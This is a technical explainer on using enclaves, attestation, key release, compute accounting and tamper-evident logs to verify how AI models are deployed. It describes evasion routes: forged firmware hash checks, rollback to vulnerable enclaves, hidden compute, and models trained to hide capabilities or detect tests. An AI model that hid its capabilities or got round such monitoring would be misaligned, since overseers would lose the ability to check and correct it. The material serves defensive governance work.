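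A matching measurement shows the provider that the server loaded a particular set of bytes, but not what those bytes do. To find that out, a reviewer usually reads the source code. But the server runs a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from source code, so the reviewer also needs a reason to believe that the binary came from the source they read.

Reproducible builds let anyone check which source code a measurement corresponds to. The developer publishes the source and arranges the build so that anyone who repeats it gets the same bytes, and hence the same measurement. Without reproducible builds, a user can tell that an enclave is running some fixed software but not which software, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). With them, one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. Nobody outside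 the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode. Trask and colleagues accept this because every customer gets the same version, so an operator cannot vary it to target one victim.

Hess and colleagues describe an attack that is possible when builds are not reproducible. At the time of the audit, someone at Meta compiled the virtual machine's boot firmware by hand and put it in internal storage. An engineer with access could have replaced it with a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash when checking the next files to load. The altered firmware would behave normally in tests, and Meta would approve its measurement along with other changes. The engineer could then generate malicious start-up files until the hash of one began with the expected 4 bytes. This takes about 4 billion attempts on average, which is practical on ordinary computers,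 while matching all 32 bytes is not practical on any computer.

Meta's remedy was build provenance, a record of which source and build process produced each binary. Meta now builds binaries automatically from version-controlled source and checks the provenance of what it deploys. This makes it much harder for a lone engineer to covertly add code, but an outsider has to trust Meta's build system. Hess and colleagues considered the issue only partly resolved, since unaffiliated reviewers still could not get full assurance from the source. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, a white paper on running AI models in enclaves, treats the build environment as a separate component of the system for security purposes.

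Even a well-documented build helps only if the relying party knows which builds the operator may run. To make this known, the developer enters the measurement of each release in a public transparency log, an append-only record designed so that anyone can detect later changes to its entries. WhatsApp's app checks measurements against a third party's log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a separate audit, identifies that party as the internet company Cloudflare and notes that it also logs hashes of the model's prompts.

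At first the app would accept an entry from a test log that nobody monitored. Entries also never expired, so an insider could go back to an old release with a known flaw. The app now accepts only trusted logs, and entries for virtual machine images expire after three weeks. It still depends on Cloudflare being honest, and that dependence was one of the eight issues Meta left open.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, is the best-known example of a public release log. Apple's announcement, as 9to5Mac quotes it, promised that devices would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system and the applications, so that researchers could compare it with the measurement in the log. Apple's *Security research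 on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list the releases, check the log for consistency, download the binaries and start a release in a virtual machine. Researchers can then send requests to a demonstration model or modify the software to see how it behaves.

This arrangement makes it difficult for Apple to run a secret version for selected users, because their devices would refuse to connect, but it doesn't stop Apple from releasing a bad version openly. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, according to the copy of its text on ComputerBase, so users may rely on software that no outside researcher has examined. A researcher who receives a binary also has to work out what it does, which is slower than reading source code. Finding a problem after release may be acceptable for message summaries, but a regulator of medical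 software would probably want the review done first.

Smaller organisations can copy parts of this design. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 hardware, combines processor and GPU attestation with verifiable software logs. In a test with a small Llama model, it increased GPU time per request by less than 10%.

Knowing exactly which code is running does not show that the code enforces the condition. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a user who runs an AI assistant in an Amazon enclave and verifies that it is the exact image they chose. The assistant sends every prompt to Anthropic's Claude, outside the enclave, so Anthropic receives the user's data even though the attestation is correct and nothing has malfunctioned.

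The hospital's software could fail in a similar way. One version might restrict tools through written instructions telling the model to use only the two on the list. Another might have an ordinary program that intercepts each tool call and rejects any other tool. Both would produce a stable measurement and could have public source code. But the first version works only if the model obeys its instructions, which attestation does not check. The forum post *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* makes the same distinction. It uses attestation to show that the agreed program ran, and treats the language model's behaviour as a separate, alignment-style problem. A provider that wants to enforce the tool condition should therefore insist on the second version and pay someone to read the intercepting program.

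### Changes after launch

The launch measurement describes the machine at one moment. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash. Automatic updates can have the same effect without bad intent. So can an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program to take control of it while it runs.

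Designers can remove the means of changing a running system. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out privileged access for its own engineers, even during a serious outage, and any way of loading software that would create such access. If the hospital did the same, its administrators could not log in to repair the model's server and would have to restart it with a new approved release. That is inconvenient, but the launch measurement would stay informative for much longer.

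Where software does have to load components later, run-time measurement can record them. The software hashes each new component before using it and extends a register with the hash, by the same rule as during start-up. Intel TDX has registers for this. On AMD hardware, designers can add a virtual TPM, a software version of the measuring chip that runs inside the virtual machine with higher privileges than the operating system. AMD suggested using a virtual TPM for the ACPI problem at WhatsApp.

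In the toy version with two-digit numbers, the approved server's register ended start-up at 73. Suppose an administrator adds a third tool, with hash 40, on Monday. The register becomes 73 × 3 + 40 = 259, which is cut to its last two digits, 59. On Tuesday the administrator reloads the approved settings file, with hash 30, and the register becomes 59 × 3 + 30 = 207, which is cut to 07. A report on Wednesday shows 07 instead of 73, even though the current settings are the approved ones. The launch measurement alone would not have revealed either change.

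A restart would clear the register, so the administrator could hide the episode by rebooting on Tuesday night. The verifier can detect the restart if it has stored the enclave's previous connection key, because the software generates a new key pair each time it starts. The provider could then ask why the server restarted, although the reason will often be routine maintenance.

A more basic limit is that run-time measurement covers only what the software is written to hash, which is normally files as they load, not the contents of memory afterwards. An attacker can therefore take over an approved program in memory without changing the register. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Because a launch measurement does not update after launch, this would require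 software that keeps re-measuring those parts and a mechanism that stops the machine, and the model would have to be unable to interfere with either.

### Certifying a fact about the model

The evidence described so far identifies software and files. A regulator may care more about how the model behaves, which a hash of the weights does not show. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security hardware on AI chips, argues that capabilities and safety properties are also hard to verify from technical claims about training, and that testing the trained model is more useful.

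Property attestation certifies a fact about a model as well as the identity of its code. An enclave runs a test on the model and signs a statement linking the model's hash to the result. This can be done without showing the regulator the weights or the provider the test questions.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype with three steps:

- **Preparation.** An enclave can compress the model by storing its weights at lower precision, and publish a signed link between the hash of the original and the hash of the compressed version.
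- **Audit.** A fresh enclave attests to its software. The provider sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated compartment that prevents the test program or the model from interfering with the rest of the software. It then signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes this in a transparency log.
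- **Use.** Another enclave fetches the audit record, loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result.

The last step makes the audit useful to the hospital's regulator, because without it a provider could have one model audited and deploy another. Each user session also gets a new enclave with empty memory, which limits how far the machine's state can differ from its state at launch.

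Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions; ToxicChat, which tests responses to toxic prompts; and a third that compares the model's summaries with reference texts. For comparison, they repeated the tests without an enclave on two machines, one with the same number of processor cores and one with the same hourly price. They also ran the model at 16-bit precision on a GPU.

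| | Enclave | No enclave, same cores | No enclave, same price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without one. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for those unprotected cores. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap came from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Confidential GPUs would remove that part of the gap, as they are usually only a few per cent slower than unprotected ones.

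Faster hardware would not stop a provider from repeating the audit and showing only the best run. The first three columns come from the same compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences in score to randomness in text generation. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The signature proves that one run scored 51.4%. A provider that could pick its best run would gain a few points, so the regulator needs a record of all the runs. Trask and colleagues cite an AI lab that tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

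The compressed model also scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the compressed model can stand in for an audit of the original, but the table shows that the two models can behave differently. If the hospital runs the original, the regulator should ask for an audit of the original.

A valid test result can also mislead if the developer has trained the model to do well on that particular test or to hide what it can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives this as a reason to keep the questions secret from the developer. Secrecy makes it hard to prepare the model for specific questions, but the model might still detect that it is being tested.

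Some auditors want to look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed a way to do this and tested it in June 2026 with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services. The design builds on *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) explains that the developer and the auditor first check which software is running, then the developer puts its weights into an enclave and the auditor adds a test program. The auditor can record the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and can alter them to see how its behaviour changes. Controls on outgoing data restrict and monitor what the auditor takes away, because detailed internal data could reveal the model's design or help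 someone copy it.

The test used vllm-lens, an inspection tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode made the inspected runs 33–38% slower, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary use. The tool itself added little delay, but it prevents the software from bundling its commands to the GPU, and confidential mode relies on that bundling for its speed.

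Those percentages exclude the slowdown from the inspection tool, which is larger. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal operation, 1.567 seconds with the inspection tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool in confidential mode. The last figure is nearly five times the first, mostly because of the inspection. That delay would be tolerable for an occasional audit but not for every patient. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which describes a closely matching design, says that the enclave technology is ready for production but that the inspection layer still needs to be built and tested.

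GLM-5.1 and Llama are open models, so a leak would have done little harm. Google DeepMind took a real risk in August 2026, when it let outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, in an enclave with an H100 GPU. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google could not see the test prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing research institute that used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial, run by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, used only public material.

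Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, AVERI and OpenMined, acknowledge several limits of the pilot. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. The evaluators were using the enclave to protect their prompts from Google, but Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. The pilot shows that a developer and an auditor can agree to work this way, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal.

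According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main bottleneck. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

### How far a valid report should raise confidence

A regulator cannot establish every premise with certainty, but it can ask how likely a breaching operator would be to produce a valid report anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the answer into a level of confidence:

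P(compliant | valid) = P(valid | compliant) × P(compliant) / P(valid)

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 operators and believes from experience that 900 of them comply. A compliant operator produces a valid report 99% of the time and otherwise fails to because of an error, such as a missed update to the reference values. The table compares a strict scheme, where a breaching operator gets a valid report 2% of the time, with a leaky one, where the rate is 50%. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

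| | Strict scheme | Leaky scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports from the 900 compliant operators | 891 | 891 |
| Valid reports from the 100 breaching operators | 2 | 50 |
| Confidence in compliance after a valid report | 891 / 893 = 99.8% | 891 / 941 = 94.7% |

Before any report, the regulator had a 10% doubt about each operator. A valid report reduces that doubt to about 0.2% under the strict scheme, but only to 5.3% under the leaky one. Even if both schemes use identical cryptography, the difference could come entirely from an unmeasured settings disk, or from code that instructs the model to follow a rule without enforcing it.

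A failed report does not prove that an operator did anything wrong. Nine of the 107 operators that fail under the strict scheme are compliant, as are nine of the 59 that fail under the leaky scheme. Under either scheme, a regulator that automatically revoked credentials after a failure would punish some compliant hospitals.

Asking for more reports may not help the leaky scheme, because an administrator who has found an unmeasured file will pass every time. The regulator then learns almost nothing new from a second valid report. That report would raise confidence to 97.2% if breaching operators instead had an independent 50% chance of passing each time. A regulator with a limited budget would do better to pay for one thorough review of what the measurement leaves out than to demand daily reports instead of weekly ones.

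## Proving that a model stayed in an enclave

The hospital's first deployment condition is that the weights stay in an enclave. Anyone who relies on that condition probably wants three things to be true:

- The decrypted weights were never outside attested memory, which is the protected memory of a machine that passed attestation.
- No other usable copy of the weights existed.
- Nobody ran the model anywhere else.

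Attestation directly supports only the claim about memory, since a report from the hospital's server doesn't cover copies of the weights on other disks or servers. To rule out such copies, the provider needs further evidence, such as a record of every key it released and measurements of what else runs at the site. But if the only readable weights are in the attested server's memory, nobody can run the model elsewhere, so most of the effort goes into controlling who can decrypt the weights.

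### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

In attested key release, the provider delivers the weights encrypted and hands over the decryption key only after checking the receiving machine's attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a general design, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives a similar sequence for machines that a customer runs. For the hospital, the steps would be:

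1. The provider builds and signs the virtual machine image, encrypts the weights and writes a policy that lists the measurements it accepts. The hospital receives the image and the encrypted weights. The image contains no secrets, because the hospital could extract them by taking it apart.
2. The hospital launches the image on approved hardware. Software inside it creates a temporary key pair and asks the key service for the decryption key. The verifier replies with a nonce.
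3. The software collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs, tied to that nonce and to the temporary public key.
4. The verifier runs its usual checks on the evidence and compares it with the provider's policy. It refuses if anything fails, including a GPU in an unapproved state.
5. The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded. It then encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so that only the machine that sent the evidence can open it.
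6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting the doctors' questions.

Usually one key encrypts the weights, and a master key that never leaves the key service encrypts that key. The hospital stores the encrypted key next to the encrypted weights, and the key service decrypts it in step 5. This lets the provider replace the master key without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights.

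A hospital that skips these steps has only an unreadable file. Key release is therefore stronger than a report that a regulator reads afterwards, because the hospital cannot use the model until its server has passed attestation.

But the check happens at launch, and the weights may then stay in memory for months. They stay in the enclave only if the measured software never sends them outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want a program that uses the weights only to run the model and can reach only a short list of outside services. If a crash handler in that program copied the machine's memory to the hospital's disk, the weights would leave the enclave and the measurement would still be correct.

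NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is candid about what its design excludes. It protects against an administrator reading the machine's memory and against an attacker taking unencrypted weights from a disk. It does not protect against:

- a malicious image from the provider
- flaws in the software that runs the model
- an application that logs its own data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
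- side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use
- physical attack.

In a cloud data centre, a physical attack would probably come from an outsider or a rogue employee. Here the suspected party is the hospital, which owns the building and the server, so physical attacks are an obvious route for it, and NVIDIA excludes them from its threat model.

### Who runs the key service

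Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The provider's cloud account is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over an administrator's account can edit the policy and give themselves the key. Using a machine the provider owns removes that risk, but the provider then has to build a secure key service, check attestation reports correctly and protect a connection that may cross the internet.

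The third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so the key never exists outside protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND, an American research organisation, effectively requires this at the top two of its five security levels for model weights. Those levels are for models that capable state hackers might try to steal. Such a service is hard to build because some virtual machine enclaves have no safe place to store a key when they shut down.

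In NVIDIA's sequence, the provider uploads its keys to a key service on the customer's premises. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the assurance fails if anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service and only software rules protect it. NVIDIA addresses this by assigning key release to a separate authority that, by default, does not administer the host. If the hospital's IT department filled both roles, one administrator could change the policy, release the key to an ordinary server and copy the weights. Every attestation report from the approved server would still be valid. The provider should insist on running the key service itself or appoint an outside company to do it.

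Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the decryption key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A regulator may learn more from the key log than from any single attestation report, since the log shows how many machines received the key and when. But if the provider keeps the log, the regulator has to trust it to record every release of the key.

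The verifier can also be independent of the cloud provider. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of one of Google's enclave services can have Intel check the evidence before a key is released. Google then does not vouch for its own machines, although Intel makes some of the hardware it checks.

### Renewing and withdrawing permission

Withdrawing a key is harder than releasing one. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* includes an emergency stop on key release, which requires a documented authority and an audit record. A stop prevents the hospital's server from getting the key again after a restart, but it does not erase weights the server has already loaded.

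The provider can deal with this by granting a lease. For instance, the measured software would erase the weights after 24 hours unless the key service renewed permission on the basis of a new report. If the hospital cut the network connection to block a revocation message, the lease would run out. A timed lease requires a trusted clock, which many enclaves lack, but a lease that ends after 50,000 answers would not need one. The hospital could reset the count by restarting the server, but that would also wipe the weights, and the key service would receive a new request.

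A dishonest administrator can also get around a revocation by running old software. Suppose the provider approves version 1 of the image, discovers a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it, and ships version 2. If the policy still accepts version 1, the administrator can launch the old image, obtain the key with a genuine report, and use the flaw to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

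NVIDIA's lifecycle guidance advises keeping the reference values for earlier images so that an operator can roll back if an update fails. That is sensible for ordinary bugs, but the provider should delete a version's values as soon as anyone finds a security flaw in it. The verifier also needs current information about revoked certificates. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* treats missing or expired revocation data as a failed verification, so a lapse at an outside service could keep the hospital's model offline after a restart.

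### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each provider could write its own release policy and the software to enforce it. In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells enclave services, released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the model's weights, and a key broker applies them. The exchange is much like the hospital's, with a single-use challenge and a key sealed to one launch. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

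OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The public materials test much less. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 cases check the protocol's logic against synthetic certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A developer whose software passes all 91 knows that it follows the protocol's rules, but needs to test it separately on the machine they plan to use to find out whether it would recognise a genuine H100 or reject a fake one.

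OPAQUE also acknowledges that the broker could not detect a report forged with an extracted key and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

### Which developers offer such deployments

Google's on-premises Gemini service is the most established offering among the large developers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that it ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models for customers who use their own hardware and stay connected to Google. Customers with the air-gapped version, which runs on Google's equipment with no outside connection, already had Gemini. Cirrascale, a cloud company, also offers both versions.

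An air-gapped system suits a hospital that worries about leaks, but it complicates renewal. The provider cannot send a nonce to a machine it cannot reach, so the key service has to be on site or someone has to carry messages in and out. Sambi's announcement emphasises the customer's control over its data and describes no evidence that a regulator could check.

NVIDIA says that SpaceXAI, another AI developer, uses confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect its weights on Dell systems that businesses run on their own premises. Anthropic has helped publish a design, and its models reach most customers through its own service or its cloud partners. Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel enclaves and Blackwell GPUs together, according to Lugani and Narjala. Google is the operator there, and Apple's users have not chosen to trust it.

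NVIDIA intends its June 2026 reference architecture for developers that want to do the same with their latest models. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one validated set of software, built around products from the security company Fortanix, and says that other key managers could fill the same role. The company also sells a "confidential bare metal" option, in which the AI developer operates dedicated machines on someone else's premises and verifies them itself. With this option, the hospital's administrators would no longer run the model. A regulator would have to watch the provider more closely, because the provider would also be the operator.

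### Copies made before encryption

Key release controls only the encrypted copy of a model. Developers normally train on ordinary servers, so readable weights, and perhaps readable intermediate versions and backups, exist before anyone encrypts the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave backups outside the scope of their design but note that an insecure backup could defeat it.

They describe two ways to reduce the problem. The developer can harden its training servers and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them. Or it can train the model inside an enclave and encrypt the weights there, so that even its own staff never hold a readable copy. The second approach gives much better evidence, because an enclave can attest to the software that created and encrypted the weights. With the first, a regulator can inspect the disks the developer says it wiped, but has to accept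 the developer's word that there are no copies on other disks.

If the weights appear on a public website, the hospital cannot use its reports and the key log to show whether the weights came from its server or from a backup at the provider. An insurer covering the hospital against a leak would want to know how many other readable copies existed before agreeing to a price.

Someone could also steal the encrypted copy and wait for a leaked key or a breakthrough in code-breaking. The hospital could record the sealed key as it crosses the network and keep it with the encrypted copy. Revoking the credential would not remove either from the hospital's disks.

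### A second virtual machine on the same host

The hospital's administrators run the hypervisor, so they can start another virtual machine alongside the approved one. An NVIDIA slide deck, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, shows this as a normal feature. Its example server has four GPUs, with two assigned to one confidential virtual machine, one to another, and one to an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that such machines cannot observe each other, so the approved one cannot report what the others are doing.

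If the neighbour holds only the encrypted weights, it can't run the restricted model. If it is a second copy of the approved image, it can pass attestation and request the key, but the request will appear in the key log, and the provider can refuse it by setting a limit of one active server. The danger is a neighbour with readable weights from somewhere else, because it never needs to contact the key service.

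The neighbour could also run a different model. This would not breach the hospital's enclave condition, but it matters to a regulator that wants to know everything a site does with its hardware. Attestation would not show the regulator what runs in virtual machines that don't take part.

### A model spread over many GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the standard confidential mode allowed only one GPU for each virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A separate mode puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says that attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but traffic between GPUs is unencrypted, which improves performance. An operator with physical access to the server, such as a hospital, might be able to tap that traffic even if every GPU had passed attestation.

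NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system protects a full rack, placing 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them in a single security domain. That would be enough to hold very large models. Deployments across several racks or separate servers need additional design work, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude connections between accelerators from their paper.

Suppose the provider splits a model across four servers and one of them fails attestation. If the key service has already released one key for the whole model to the other three, they may send a quarter of the weights to a machine the hospital can read. The provider could avoid this by encrypting each quarter with a different key and withholding all four keys until every server has passed. The servers would also have to check one another's reports before exchanging data. A regulator should ask for evidence about the group, including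 which machines belong to it, instead of individual reports.

### Limiting what can leave

Weights are large, so a slow connection makes them hard to steal over a network. Gloria Z values this kind of limit because it depends on the physical capacity of a cable and holds even if the software fails. Take one terabyte of weights, which is about 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, and an outgoing link capped at 1 megabit per second:

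10^12 bytes × 8 = 8 × 10^12 bits

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days

A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take 23 days, with some loss of quality. But a text-only service could use a much slower link. At 50 kilobits per second, the hospital could send about three 2,000-character answers every second, and the full terabyte would take about five years to transfer.

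The cap works well against a remote hacker but less well against the hospital, which could replace the cable or carry a disk out of the building. The provider would need to seal the equipment or inspect the wiring. The cap would also have to surround the whole group of GPUs, because the links between them must be very fast.

A narrow link also does little to prevent distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Sharif's 2026 draft standard for attesting AI models cites a case in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with a leading model. At 2,000 characters each, 16 million answers would total 32 gigabytes, which the 1-megabit link could carry in three days.

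During those three days, the weights could remain in attested memory, with no other copy and no other machine running the model. The hospital would have fully met its enclave condition, but the provider would still have lost much of what the condition was meant to protect. Limiting questions would help more than limiting bandwidth. With 1,000 doctors and a quota of 40 questions each per day, 16 million exchanges would take 400 days. The measured software can enforce the quota, so attestation can support it.

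### Accounting for the rest of a site

A regulator with a large data centre to oversee has a bigger version of the second-machine problem. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, whose operator hides 1% of the capacity. The hidden share is 100 GPUs:

10,000 × 10^15 × 1% = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

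The figure of 10^24 operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The calculation assumes that the GPUs run at full speed. At half speed, which is more realistic, the operator would need 231 days. Either way, the violation would take less than a year, and valid reports from 99% of the GPUs would not reveal it.

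Compute accounting tries to close this gap by comparing the work an operator declares with the total work its chips could have done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three methods that use outside measurements. One starts by counting the hours for which chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the servers. The verifier then estimates how many of those hours the declared work needed:

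chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

An operator can hide a large amount of work if the verifier underestimates utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. In one day, the 10,000 GPUs provide 240,000 chip-hours. Suppose the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, and the operator declares exactly enough work to fill the day at that rate. If its engineers have secretly reached 55%, they can finish the declared work in about 218,000 chip-hours and have 22,000 left over. That is 9% of the site's capacity, enough to reach 10^24 operations in 23 days at 55% utilisation.

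If the verifier assumes 55% utilisation to be safe, an honest operator at 50% can account for only 91% of its chip-hours and appears to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed utilisation, possibly with compensation. In their report, real utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software, so a margin of error below 1% seems unlikely any time soon.

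Another method estimates the number of operations by measuring the energy each chip uses and multiplying it by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the type of arithmetic, the clock speed, the temperature and the amount of data moving through memory. Meta saw the speed of its Llama 3 training vary by 1–2% with the time of day, which is as large as the share the operator in Gloria Z's example wants to hide. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

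The remaining method uses patterns instead of totals. Power use and network traffic rise and fall differently when a model is being trained than when it is answering questions. A verifier can record the expected pattern for each declared job, perhaps by running it on a trusted machine, and look for chip-hours that don't fit. An operator might respond by running a job on fewer chips while imitating its normal pattern. Baker and colleagues list this as an attack that researchers still need to assess.

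Gloria Z adds memory challenges. The verifier picks random parts of the declared weights and asks a GPU for a quick calculation that uses them. The answer arrives late if the GPU has to fetch the weights from elsewhere instead of reading them from its own fast memory. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and holds 70 gigabytes of declared weights. Frequent challenges would make it difficult to swap in another large model, but 10 gigabytes would remain free for a small one unless the verifier filled that space too.

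No single measurement is precise enough, so both works propose combining several, recomputing samples of the declared work, and tapping network links. An operator giving a false account would then have to keep it consistent across all of these checks. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually work but say developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Accounting at a known site also cannot reveal a secret one, and they treat finding secret sites as a separate problem for whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

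These methods suit uses of AI that occupy thousands of chips for months, but running a stolen copy takes far less computing. McCann-Sayles and Verma ran a model with about 744 billion parameters on eight GPUs. A hospital employee who had copied weights of that size could rent eight GPUs from a cloud company, and no meter in the hospital would detect their use. For small operators, the provider therefore has to concentrate on preventing readable copies of the weights.

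## Proving that outputs were logged

A model whose weights never leave the enclave can still recommend a fatal dose. The hospital's second deployment condition is that it logs every output, so that an investigator can find such a recommendation afterwards. For this to work, the log needs four properties.

| Property | How the hospital could undermine it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic: the approved software wrote every entry | Write entries by hand after an accident | Signatures |
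| Unaltered: nobody has changed an entry since | Change a dose from 50 milligrams to 5 | Hash chains and Merkle trees |
| Complete: every output has an entry | Never record the fatal recommendation | Releasing an answer only after logging it |
| Available: an investigator can still read the entries | Lose the disk | Copies outside the hospital |

Signatures and hashes make it easy to prove that log entries are authentic and unaltered. Proving that the log is complete is much harder, because signatures and hashes can't protect an entry that was never written.

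### Signatures and hash chains

The software in the enclave can sign each log entry with the same attested key that ties outputs to the machine. Each signature takes well under a millisecond. Signing prevents the hospital from forging entries, but not from deleting them.

A hash chain makes deletions and changes detectable. Each entry updates a running value, called the head, by the same rule that extends a measurement register during start-up. In the toy version (3 times the old value plus the new hash, keeping the last two digits), four entries with hashes 11, 24, 36 and 42 produce the heads 11, 57, 07 and 63. If the hospital changes the second entry so that its hash is 25, the final head becomes 72.

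The chain only helps if somebody outside the hospital has a copy of the head. Otherwise the hospital can change an entry and recompute everything after it, which takes seconds even for a long log. It could also drop the last entry and present a valid chain that ends at 07. An insurer that received the head, 63, on Monday would notice either change.

Neither technique keeps the log available. A 64-character head cannot restore a lost file, so someone else has to store copies of the entries as well as the head.

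### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To show that one entry belongs under today's head, the hospital has to supply every later entry, or at least its hash. With 1,000 doctors asking 40 questions a day, the log would pass a million entries in less than four weeks.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs instead. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the standard definition. They wrote it for public logs of website certificates, which let the owner of a web address discover certificates that someone issued without permission, but the same structure works for any data:

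leaf = H(0 || entry)

node = H(1 || left || right)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a node as an entry. Here is a toy tree with eight entries, in which each node is 3 times the left value plus the right value, cut to two digits:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 11, 24, 36, 42, 59, 63, 70, 85 |
| Pairs | 57, 50, 40, 95 |
| Groups of four | 21, 15 |
| Root | 78 |

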